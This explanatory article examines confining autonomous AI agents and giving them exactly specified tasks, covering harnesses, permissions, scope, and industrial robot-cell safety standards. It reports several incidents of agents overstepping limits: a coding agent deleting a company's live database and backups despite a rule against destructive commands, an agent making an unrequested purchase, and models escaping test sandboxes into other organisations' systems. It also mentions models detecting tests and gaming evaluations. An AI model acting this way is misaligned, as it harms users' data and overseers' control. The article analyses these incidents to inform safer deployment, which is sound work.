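# Confining autonomous AI to human-free environments and giving it exact tasks

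## What confinement and exact instruction mean

Confining an autonomous AI system means running it only where its actions cannot reach bystanders or anything that people depend on. Giving it an exact task means writing down, before it starts, its goal, the means it may use, the effects it must not have and when it must stop. Some engineers and researchers think an autonomous system should run only when both conditions are met. Factories have long applied a version of this idea by fencing off robots, and software companies now apply another to AI models that write and run code.

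Each condition partly compensates for weaknesses in the other. An enclosure limits the damage when the instructions have a gap, and good instructions matter most for whatever the enclosure still lets through. But several words in the proposal ("autonomous", "human-free", "permission") have more than one ordinary meaning, so people can agree on its wording and still disagree about what to build.

### An agent at work

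An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model cannot do this alone. A language model takes in text and produces text. According to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), it has no memory between calls, answers one prompt and stops. Its output can include a request to use a tool, but other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness also sends the model its instructions, returns the results of each action and ends the run.

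The word "harness" has no settled meaning. Hugging Face distinguishes the harness from the "scaffold", the prompts and tool descriptions the model works from, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Makers of coding agents mostly use "harness" in a broad sense, to mean everything in the agent except the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness puts this request at the end of a long prompt, after the standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to and a note of the folder it is working in. The model responds with a request to run a command that prints the file's current contents. The harness runs the command on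 the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request, here a note that the diagram is in place. The user may then reply that something is missing, which starts the loop again.

For safety, what the agent does in the middle of that loop, such as changing a file, matters more than its closing message, which only claims that the change was made. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, whose final text may say that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

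The tool list also gives only a rough idea of what the AI can do. Bolin's sample has four entries: shell commands, a plan, web search and a weather forecast. The shell tool alone can run almost any command the machine accepts, so that one entry covers a very wide range of actions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts in it through effectors. A driverless truck fits this definition, as does a coding program such as Codex. An agent's operating environment is everything, physical or digital, that it can sense or affect while it works.

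### Three meanings of "human-free"

People use "human-free" for at least three different arrangements:

1. No person is within physical reach of the system. A robot in a locked cell is the plain case.
2. No live person, and no system that people rely on, is within reach over a network. An agent that works on a copy of a company's database, on a machine with no route to the original, meets this condition.
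3. No person supervises the system. It plans, acts and finishes without anyone approving its steps or watching them.

Any of these conditions can hold without the others. A coding agent in a data centre has nobody nearby to injure, but it may be able to reach the records of thousands of people with one command. An agent on a sealed test machine can have an engineer reading every command.

For confinement, a human-free environment is one where the agent cannot reach, physically or over a network, any bystander or any system that people rely on. The agent may well still have a human supervisor. Feng and colleagues give a good reason to treat supervision separately. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it for any given capability and environment. With the same model, tools and computer,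 the user could be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant comments and requests changes but may be unable to take over the controls. An agent that can call only a calculator might run all day in the background without supervision. It would be more autonomous than an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback, even though the calculator agent can do far less.

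People disagree about whether to remove the supervisor. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users cede more control, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Their autonomy scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to a model that creates and executes new code, the level at which they consider the system to be in control.

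The paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways, and the difference matters for confinement. In the text, such an agent writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels requires only that it create and execute code, so an ordinary coding agent already qualifies. Under the text's narrower definition, a coding agent inside an enclosure it cannot escape may not qualify. A reader who uses that definition could therefore accept the paper's conclusion and still be comfortable with an unsupervised agent in a sealed environment.

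In a post on Auto-review, a Codex feature, OpenAI argues that step-by-step approval is not a very effective control, because users who lack expertise or get tired approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. In its internal traffic, the company found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which comes close to allowing any program. Constant requests for approval also slow the work. Auto-review therefore sends requests to act outside the sandbox to a second agent, which grades them. OpenAI sells Codex and gains from fewer interruptions, so its case for Auto-review deserves more suspicion than its account of the problems with user approval.

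Anthropic's usage data fit the diagnosis. According to figures from an Anthropic study reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, new users ran the coding agent Claude Code with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% as users gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that these users also interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Some of the rise may be due to selection, since people who distrust a tool tend to stop using it.

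The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "human in the loop" as people reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. By that definition, a session in which every action is approved automatically has no human in the loop, even if a person is nearby. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that such a session cedes control in exactly the way they warn about. Either way, a supervisor who doesn't review actions is a poor substitute for confinement.

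### Able, permitted, asked

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* both follow the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It then sent the hosting company, Railway, a command to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, during which rental firms had no access to bookings and customer records. Two days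 after the incident, Crane confirmed that he had the data back.

Three terms keep the parts of this case separate.

An affordance is an action the agent can take, whether or not anyone has authorised it. Deleting the volume was an affordance because the agent could send commands to Railway, and Railway offered a command for deletion.

A permission lets its holder perform a given action on a given resource, and software outside the model enforces it. The agent held a token (a string of characters that works much like a password) whose permissions were broad enough to let it reach the live system from staging.

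Scope is the set of targets, actions and effects that the person giving the task has authorised. Deleting customer data was outside the scope of Crane's task. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model's reply included "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's later account of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one matches Crane's account of what the task was.

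The agent was able to delete the data, and it had permission in the sense that the command was valid under the rules on Railway's servers. But nobody had asked it to do so, and Crane would be right to say, in everyday speech, that he never gave it permission.

Farrant reports that the agent also had a written rule against running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's explicit approval, and disregarded it. Evidently no software enforced the rule by stopping the command. In practice the rule was part of the task specification, which is the written statement of the goal, the allowed means, the forbidden effects and the stopping conditions. It protected the database only as far as the model followed it. A token with narrower permissions would have made Railway refuse the command whatever the model produced.

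The scope of an instruction is not always clear. Anthropic's post on what its "auto mode" blocks gives an example of "scope escalation" adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a body of code, and the agent began by listing the branches on the remote server. The request didn't specify how old a branch had to be, or whether the user meant the copies on one laptop or the ones colleagues share, so an agent could exceed its scope while following a reasonable reading of the words.

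### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a scheme for policymakers around two of these terms. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) write that researchers do not agree on which capabilities or tendencies of a model could lead people to lose control of it, or at what level those become dangerous. The scheme therefore focuses on the model's surroundings, which people can change now.

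Deployment context is the use case together with the specific environment. A system that transliterates archival documents for an army and a system that takes part in its targeting both operate in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues describe a high-stakes context as one where a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to cascade because of features such as complexity or lack of time to respond. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

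They define affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system. Access to email lets it use whatever skill it has at corresponding with people. Access to cloud accounts and credentials lets it allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The guidance is to ask whether the task needs the affordance, and then to consider every action it could enable, including ones nobody has in mind.

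Permissions determine what the system may do through its affordances. It might be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish. Permission to publish, in turn, has no effect until the system can reach the site. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, an old computer security rule that a system should get only the permissions its task needs. They also advise weighing each permission against the oversight it removes.

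The scheme fits the PocketOS deletion well. A testing job could reach live customer data with a single token, a deletion command was available, and the token carried permissions the job did not need. Spending an hour on the scheme's questions beforehand would probably have prevented the loss. But the scheme lacks a separate word for scope. It uses "permissions" both for what the system is authorised to do and for what its developers have enabled it to do, and at PocketOS the two differed.

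Two cases in the playbook show the same gap more clearly because the instructions were explicit. One AI system deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying anything. Stix and colleagues class both as "deviation", which causes some harm but is easily contained and falls well short of what they mean by loss of control. PocketOS probably belongs in the same class. These incidents are evidence about how AI systems come to act outside their instructions, but they provide little evidence about catastrophe.

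The authors expect the scheme to help now and in the near future, but they acknowledge that it may become less effective over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so there will be economic and strategic pressure to loosen them. More capable systems might also persuade people to grant wider access, or get around the limits in ways nobody can yet foresee.

### Closed and open worlds

To specify a task exactly, a person must also be able to specify its setting exactly. In a closed world, a person can completely specify the possible states, allowed actions and end conditions in advance. Chess is the usual example. Its rules define the board, the pieces, every legal move and what counts as a win. The rules cover every position that can arise, even though there are too many for anyone to list.

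A public road is an open world. A ladder may slide off a van, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. No highway code covers everything that may happen, and no developer can test for it all. This "long tail" of rare events is central to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warnings about autonomous machines. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for environments with a very large set of possible scenarios, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. The deciding factor is whether developers can anticipate the scenarios, since chess, which is not open-ended, also has a very large set of them.

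Whether a world is closed depends on how the system connects to it. A chess program that exchanges moves as text works in a closed world. If it uses a robot arm to move wooden pieces, its world is no longer closed, because a player's hand may be on the board. A coding agent with a shell tool and an internet connection is also much closer to a car on a public road than to the text-based chess program. Confinement is an attempt to make part of an open world behave more like a closed one, by fencing off the road or replacing the live database with a copy.

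Confinement can prevent harm even when the rules given to an AI are incomplete. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the written policy for a flight-booking problem. The model "failed" the test as written, but found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had planned for. Because the booking was only part of a test, the loophole cost no airline anything.

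The proposal therefore has four parts, and any of them can fail while the others hold. The enclosure limits what the agent can reach. It can be a fence or a sandbox, which is a computing environment whose files, network and credentials are separate from live systems. The task specification states what the person wants and what must not happen along the way. Permissions, which software checks before allowing an action, further limit what the agent can do inside the enclosure. The fourth part is the model's own compliance, which is whether it stays within its scope when nothing else would stop it from leaving.

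## The argument for keeping autonomous systems away from people

The case for confinement doesn't assume that AI systems are hostile, or even unusually unreliable. It combines some fairly ordinary observations about machines, which come from people who disagree about what to do next. As premises, they are:

1. Nobody can rule out errors by an autonomous system.
2. In an open world, the cases its developers did not foresee never run out.
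3. People can state a goal completely only in a closed world.
4. The harm an error does depends on who and what the system can reach.

The conclusion is that an autonomous system should run only where it cannot reach bystanders or anything people rely on, and only on a task that someone has written down exactly.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the premises show only that confinement and exact instructions would reduce harm, not that the reduction is worth what people give up for it. Much of the disagreement is about that trade. Someone could accept every premise and still want driverless cars on public roads, because human drivers kill people too.

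A version of the argument reached the news in October 2026, when dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* described an open letter from 463 AI experts in 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wrote after AI models had broken out of poorly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. The signatories want anyone who develops, deploys or tests "cyber-capable" models to begin by air-gapping them (cutting them off from outside networks). This asks for much less than the full proposal, since it covers one class of model and the letter, as quoted in Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*, presents air gaps as a measure for "the short term". An international body would then set standards for giving models more access.

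### Errors nobody can rule out

Engineers can check some software against a known right answer. A lecturer at Gresham College (2026) argued that general-purpose AI has no single ground truth to check against, so verification alone cannot control it and people rely on containment. The lecturer used "containment" loosely, to include filters, monitoring and human involvement in decisions. But the same reasoning applies to an enclosure, which would limit the effects of behaviour that nobody can certify.

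AI systems are getting harder to test well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected until after release.

Small error rates also add up. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious error on each run, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one serious error over 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The runs are probably not independent, since every copy of a model shares its flaws. Errors may therefore come in clusters, with longer periods without errors and more errors at once when they do occur.

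People make mistakes too. Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose full autonomy, record the claim that agents could be more consistent than staff, whose work varies with mood, hunger and sleep. They know of no rigorous work on whether agents are consistent, and they note that the underlying language models are not. Still, if the possibility of error disqualified a worker, nobody could work, so the premise that autonomous systems make mistakes matters only in combination with a claim about how bad those mistakes would be.

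Mathematical proof looks like a better objection to the premise, because a proof can rule errors out, but one such counterexample is itself a form of confinement. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an architecture that provides provable safety guarantees in continuous control systems by sandboxing an unverified AI controller. The proof concerns the enforcement around the AI model, so it holds whatever model is inside.

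### The long tail since 2024

The claim about unforeseen cases comes mainly from *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of Brooks' laws is that, unless people carefully restrict where they use an AI system, there will always be a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix. He adds that the fixes are "AI-complete", by which he roughly means that each fix takes a more capable AI system than the one it would produce.

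Brooks uses the history of chess to explain why progress in closed worlds misleads people. Claude Shannon outlined a chess program in 1950, and by the 1990s a machine had beaten the world champion, largely because computers had become faster. Brute force doesn't work on the road, where a driver deals with a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. According to Brooks, a system without such general abilities needs training on each of these events.

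The argument depends heavily on that condition, which later progress has weakened. Brooks wrote that large language models "cannot reason at all" and that the competence of AI systems tends to be very narrow. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by systems that also write software and answer expert-level science questions. Reasoning can be defined so that none of this counts, but Brooks made his claim because he thought talk of "reasoning" leads people to mispredict how well the technology will work. Predictions for the next two years based on his claim would also have been poor.

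He also wrote that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes. That rate described two fleets at one point in time, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

Other parts of his case have held up better. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of leading systems "jagged". At the start of 2026, these systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. A driver facing a sheet of styrofoam needs this sort of ability, though newer models may have closed some of the gaps.

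The long tail is probably getting shorter but not ending. That is enough to support the premise as stated, but it weakens the case for fencing off any particular system. Human drivers also face endless surprises. The useful facts about a system are how often it handles a situation badly and what is nearby when it does.

In 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross held a meeting of robotics and AI experts to learn from civilian systems. Its report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), concludes that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the environment and the task, especially where a failure could injure people or damage property. This gradual standard seems a better guide than a sharp line between open and closed worlds. A warehouse is more complex than a chessboard and much simpler than a street market, so it can tolerate an intermediate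 amount of autonomy.

### Goals that nobody can finish writing

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He thinks this is workable in a laboratory or on a simulated chessboard, but that outside such settings people have very little chance of stating the objective completely enough to ensure that a more capable machine pursuing it produces good outcomes.

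Russell's main example is the software that selects content for social media. Companies typically give it a simple objective, such as getting more clicks, and intend it to do this by showing people what they like. But the objective doesn't prohibit changing the users, and Russell argues that this is another way to get clicks, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to serve.

The premise is easier to apply with a more precise definition of a closed world. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, repeat three distinctions drawn by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. An environment is accessible if the agent can get complete and accurate information about it, deterministic if each action has a single guaranteed effect, and static if nothing changes except through the agent's actions. A company's live database is not static, because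 customers keep adding to it, but a frozen copy is, and an agent can read all of it. Copying the data protects the original and also leaves the person writing the task with far fewer possibilities to consider.

Russell himself concludes instead that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. He cites a result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that such a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, or at least no incentive to prevent it.

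An example with invented numbers shows why. A robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its user. If it acts at once, the average value is +2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it lets the user decide, and the user knows which case is real and blocks the bad one, the average is +5, so waiting for the user is the best choice. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting.

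This is in tension with the proposal. If a system treats an exact task as complete, it lacks the doubt that gives Russell's machine a reason to defer, so it would have no reason to stop and ask even if its goal were wrong. Russell's machine also has to observe people to learn what they want, and an environment without bystanders gives it less to observe. A defender of confinement can reply that a mistaken goal does little damage where there is nobody to hurt, and that a supervisor can correct it between runs. That is a good reply as long as the enclosure holds. Russell signed the October letter, so he presumably sees no conflict in using air gaps while researchers work on something better.

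Another objection is that the premise demands too much. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system can keep a strong focus on its task without a formal specification, and that people can describe and limit the objectives of bounded tasks. Translation is one of its examples. Nobody has completely defined a good translation, yet translation services show no sign of straying from the task. This seems right, so the written task in the proposal can be exact without being complete. It has to specify what the system may touch and when it must stop, but it can leave much of the goal to ordinary understanding.

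### Who is within reach

The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine, about the simplest autonomous weapon, to distinguish two kinds of predictability. A mine may be highly reliable, going off every time something over a certain weight presses on it, and it is predictable in the narrow sense that everyone knows how it works. But its consequences are highly unpredictable, because nobody who lays a mine knows who will step on it or when. States banned these mines in 1997 after they had severely harmed civilians.

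Better engineering of the mine would not have helped, because the problem was who might walk across the field. Likewise, a perfect record of doing what its developers expect would not make an AI agent safe everywhere.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or they keep civilians out with measures such as barriers. A person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, and many are fixed in place. Their typical targets are incoming missiles, radars and warships.

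The ICRC wants states to turn parts of this practice into binding law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area, scale and situations of use, for example by confining the weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. Human supervisors would also have to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapons in time.

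These rules are close to the proposal for AI agents, with an enclosure, a bounded task and someone watching. But a place without civilians can still have people in it, such as a warship's crew. The ICRC is also campaigning for a treaty, so it has a reason to stress how well restrictive practice fits with military use, though it admits that existing practice leaves some humanitarian, ethical and legal concerns unresolved.

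The ICRC's legal reasoning also shows that the two halves of the proposal, confinement and exact tasks, need each other. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the moment of a strike. The ICRC therefore argues that a commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings, which reduce the number of possible outcomes. Confining the weapon thus makes it feasible to write adequate instructions.

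The argument also applies to software. Anyone who assigns an agent a task on a live system has to consider every record, backup and connected service it might affect. If the agent works on an isolated copy instead, a short list of forbidden effects may be enough.

Confinement also depends on exact tasks, because work done inside an enclosure is eventually used outside it. Suppose a company asks a sandboxed agent to make its payment page faster, and the agent does so by removing a fraud check. This would be specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way its author did not intend. The harm begins only when the company puts the new page on its site, where the sandbox no longer protects anyone. Only a better statement of the task or a careful check of the result would have prevented it.

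### Other answers to the same worry

Some people accept much of the argument about errors and put the limit somewhere else.

Mitchell and colleagues would limit a system's autonomy wherever it runs. They find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents and many foreseeable harms. Adewumi and colleagues take the same position, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Under that definition, an agent with a fixed written task is not fully autonomous, so the confinement proposal comes close to satisfying them. They would still insist on human oversight, and they reject an expiry date for the ban on fully autonomous systems.

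One clear advantage of a ban on full autonomy is that it still applies where confinement is impossible, such as in a hospital ward. But it depends on the person in charge paying attention. It also looks too strict for some places without people. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list bomb disposal and hazardous industrial work among the potential benefits of robotic agents.

Drexler proposes that developers provide the benefits of very capable AI through many systems that each perform bounded tasks, including the development of new services. In this model, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", agents are one kind of product among others, and general agents with wide-ranging goals offer no compelling extra value. This would remove much of the need for confinement, because a translation service, for example, can affect little beyond its task even when unconfined. Drexler doesn't claim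 that this removes all danger, since services could still help bad actors or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous general agent.

Developers have followed his advice only in part. A coding agent such as Codex is a bounded service in that people use it to write software. But it has a general-purpose model and a shell tool, so it can do far more than a translator can. Evidence since 2019 suggests that customers do find general tools compelling, whether or not the same proves true of general goals.

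The journalist Timothy Lee gives the most relaxed answer, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025). He starts from the premise that people have always delegated work to others whose aims might differ from their own, and have developed decent ways of supervising them. He had the same trouble with step-by-step approval that OpenAI describes, and soon gave Claude Code blanket permission for many common commands. He was reassured that the agent could reach only the folder it was working in. Other coding agents run each task on a separate virtual machine in the cloud.

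Lee, unlike the other writers, points out that least privilege is easier to enforce strictly on an agent than on an employee. An employee does many jobs in a week, and nobody can predict which files they'll need. With an agent, a company can create a fresh copy for each task and give it only what that task requires. People then inspect the finished work before using it. Software companies already have ways to do this: records of every change, automatic tests, review by an experienced developer, and a gradual release that might begin with one percent of users.

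Lee presents this as ordinary management, but he has adopted most of the confinement proposal. The agent works in an enclosure, on one task, usually without real user data. His main addition is the inspection at the exit, which fills the gap in the payment-page example. He seems too confident that the sandbox will be set up properly. He writes that an agent in a virtual machine can't affect the world outside it, but the laboratory incidents of 2026 showed that some can. The overly broad token at PocketOS was a more ordinary mistake of the same kind. Lee accepts that some organisations will supervise their agents badly, but he is optimistic about what careful ones can do.

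### What confinement costs

The most obvious drawback is that systems kept away from people can't do much of the valuable work that involves them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a blind person navigate a busy staircase. Nursing, teaching and driving in a city would also be ruled out.

Some of this work can be split between an agent and a person. An agent can draft a treatment plan in isolation, and a doctor can read it, change it and talk to the patient. Where the work can't be split, the ICRC's sliding scale suggests keeping the machine but reducing its autonomy, with a person directly controlling whatever could cause injury. The proposal therefore still allows AI to be used near people, but without much of the labour saving that is often the reason for using it.

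Cutting an agent off from the internet can hinder it even when its work involves nobody else. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper about confining agents' code on Linux computers, describes network access as "essential but dangerous". Coding agents need to download software packages and check current documentation. Many also contact their own language model over the network, so a strict air gap would disable them unless the model ran inside it. Isolating agents from one another can hinder them too. The *Agentic AI Security* survey cites work in which limiting agents' interactions reduced their exposure to malicious prompts that spread from one to another, but made them less efficient at working together.

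A company could partly remedy this by opening the network connection to install packages and closing it before running the tests, which usually don't need it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, argues that isolation also benefits the work itself, because a sandbox removes irrelevant material from an agent's surroundings and makes failures easier to diagnose and undo. This is a plausible argument about design more than a measurement, and it applies best to self-contained jobs, not to tasks such as finding out what happened yesterday.

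The October letter seems to accept that many models will stay connected. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, the letter calls for the range of actions open to such models to reflect how poorly anyone can predict whether their behaviour will cause a security failure. That principle makes sense, but it leaves the difficult decisions to whoever applies it. "Cyber-capable" is also a wide category. A model good at writing software is likely to be fairly good at finding flaws in software, so the default could cover most leading models.

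Competition makes all these drawbacks harder to accept. Lee quotes a 2024 paper in which Bengio, Hinton and others warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy AI widely and cut back on human checks, or "risk being outcompeted". Lee calls this a failure of imagination and argues that an organisation can isolate its agents and review their work, getting most of the benefit while keeping control. Drexler similarly sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

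They may well be right about a sensible company acting in its own interest. But a company that skips the precautions saves money, while others bear part of the resulting damage. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI sealed its tests. The pressure is already visible in the military case, where the ICRC warns of a recent trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons. Russell is more hopeful about industry. He expects economic incentives to favour rigorous standards early on, since failures would damage whole industries and not only the company at fault. His reasoning supports common rules, such as the international standards in the October letter, more than it supports letting each company choose its own level of confinement.

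Taking people out of the environment may also remove whoever would have noticed a mistake. Another of Brooks's laws is that most successful AI deployments involve a person whose intelligence makes up for the machine's failings. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks it up when it gets stuck, but hardly thinks of this as supervision. Mitchell and colleagues describe a more serious case from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people had to compare different warning systems to establish that the alarm was false.

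However, the system's own staff caught that error. Confinement removes bystanders, who are not very good at detecting errors. InfoCom reports that when Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests, two of the companies learned of it from Anthropic. A human-free environment can still have a supervisor, and probably needs one more than a busy place does, because nobody else will complain.

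Human supervision is not enough. The ICRC says a supervisor needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of taking over or switching the system off. Even then, people tend to trust the machine too much. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could stop them.

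## Physical sites with no people in them

Carmakers installed their first industrial robot in 1961, and for most of the time since, factories have kept people out of a robot's reach while it is moving. This is probably the longest-running example of a human-free environment. Decades of accident records suggest that the barriers protect people who might wander in by mistake fairly well, but are much less effective at protecting people who go in to fix something.

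### The robot cell

Engineers begin with the hazard zone, the space where the machine could hurt someone. For a robot arm, this covers everywhere the arm and its load could go, which is usually more than the path it follows in its normal job. Engineers then lay out a larger safeguarded space around the hazard zone. *Safety of machinery* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the safeguarded space as the area or volume where guards or protective devices are meant to protect people.

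A fence with a gate may enclose the safeguarded space. An interlock connects the gate to the robot's controls, so opening the gate stops the robot. If the robot takes a long time to stop, the gate can also have a lock that holds it shut until the robot stops moving.

Sensors may mark the edge instead of a fence. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams across an opening, and breaking any beam stops the robot. Laser scanners and pressure-sensitive floor mats work similarly. Unlike a fence, a light curtain doesn't block people, so it protects them only if the robot stops before they reach it.

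The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished installation, including emergency stops, interlocks on starting and restarting, and "monitored standstill", in which the controls check that a stopped robot stays still. Engineers call an installation built to this part of the standard a robot cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that a cell doesn't need a fence. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can replace it.

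A robot cell may have people in it. According to the industrial controls maker IDEC, the 2025 edition refers to collaborative tasks instead of using the term "collaborative robot". During these tasks, the robot application and an operator share a safeguarded space. Whether a cell is human-free therefore depends on the task and can change within one work cycle.

All of this applies to workplaces. ISO (2025) excludes sites where the public or non-working adults have access. People near an industrial robot have normally had training, and the employer controls who gets in. Neither condition holds when a robot is used in a shop or a home.

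### How far away the boundary has to be

A sensor field has to be far enough from the hazard zone for the machine to stop before a person arrives. Engineers long calculated this distance as S = K × T + C, where K is the person's approach speed, T is the time the system takes to stop and C allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before triggering it. The 2024 edition of the standard splits up the last term. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

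S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

D_DS is the new name for the reaching allowance. Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. K is the speed of approach, set at 2,000 mm per second for a moving hand or arm and 1,600 mm per second for a walking person. If the faster speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with the slower one, as long as the result doesn't fall below 500 mm.

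Suppose a light curtain guards the open side of a cell. The safety controls react in 0.08 seconds, the robot takes another 0.30 seconds to stop, and the engineer adds 0.02 seconds for tolerance, so T is 0.40 seconds. Assume a reaching allowance of 100 mm and a supplement of 20 mm. At hand speed:

S = 2,000 × 0.40 + 100 + 20 = 920 mm

This is above 500 mm, so walking speed is allowed:

S = 1,600 × 0.40 + 100 + 20 = 760 mm

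The curtain must be at least 760 mm from the hazard zone. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to that distance. If the brakes wear by more than the supplement allows for, a curtain that was in the right place will be too close.

These ISO distances give good protection in the ordinary case, when a person walks or reaches in, but they do not account for running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover the 760 mm in 0.19 seconds, about half the time the robot needs to stop. The standard also leaves out ejected material, radiation and fumes.

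If the machine itself moves, the engineer also has to add the distance it travels before it stops. For example, a driverless cart moving at 1.5 metres per second might react in 0.1 seconds and then brake steadily to a halt over one second. In those 1.1 seconds the cart travels 0.9 metres, and a person walking towards it covers 1.76 metres. They need to be at least 2.66 metres apart when the cart detects the person, not counting the other allowances.

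### Letting people back in

Robots jam, sensors get dirty and tools wear out, so people have to enter even the best-fenced cell. A safe entry usually goes like this:

1. The worker stops the robot with the normal control and waits for all movement to end.
2. The worker opens the gate, and the interlock prevents the robot from running automatically.
3. The worker cuts the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch, so that nobody else can turn it back on. This is known as lockout. Compressed air and raised loads also store energy, and the worker has to make those safe too.
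4. After the job, the worker leaves, checks that nobody else is inside and removes the padlock.
5. The worker closes the gate and resets the system from outside. Starting the robot takes a separate, deliberate action.

The interlock alone does not protect someone who is inside when the gate closes. ISO therefore requires the designer to check whether a whole person can fit inside the safeguarded space and, if so, to add further protection against an unexpected restart. The reset and start buttons must also be out of reach from inside, unless other sensors detect people there.

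Lockout can make a fault hard to find because the machine is switched off. Technicians sometimes have to watch the robot move, typically at low speed while holding a switch that stops it when released. While they are inside, their safety depends on the robot's controls and their own attention.

### Who gets hurt

The first robot death that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated, in 1984, happened when a worker entered the cell of a die-casting machine without turning off the power and the robot's arm struck him. CDC (1985), in a report on what seems to be the same death, judged that the safeguard was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against unintentional entry. The operator and his colleagues had also apparently not recognised that a fixed pole in the work area created a crushing point behind the robot.

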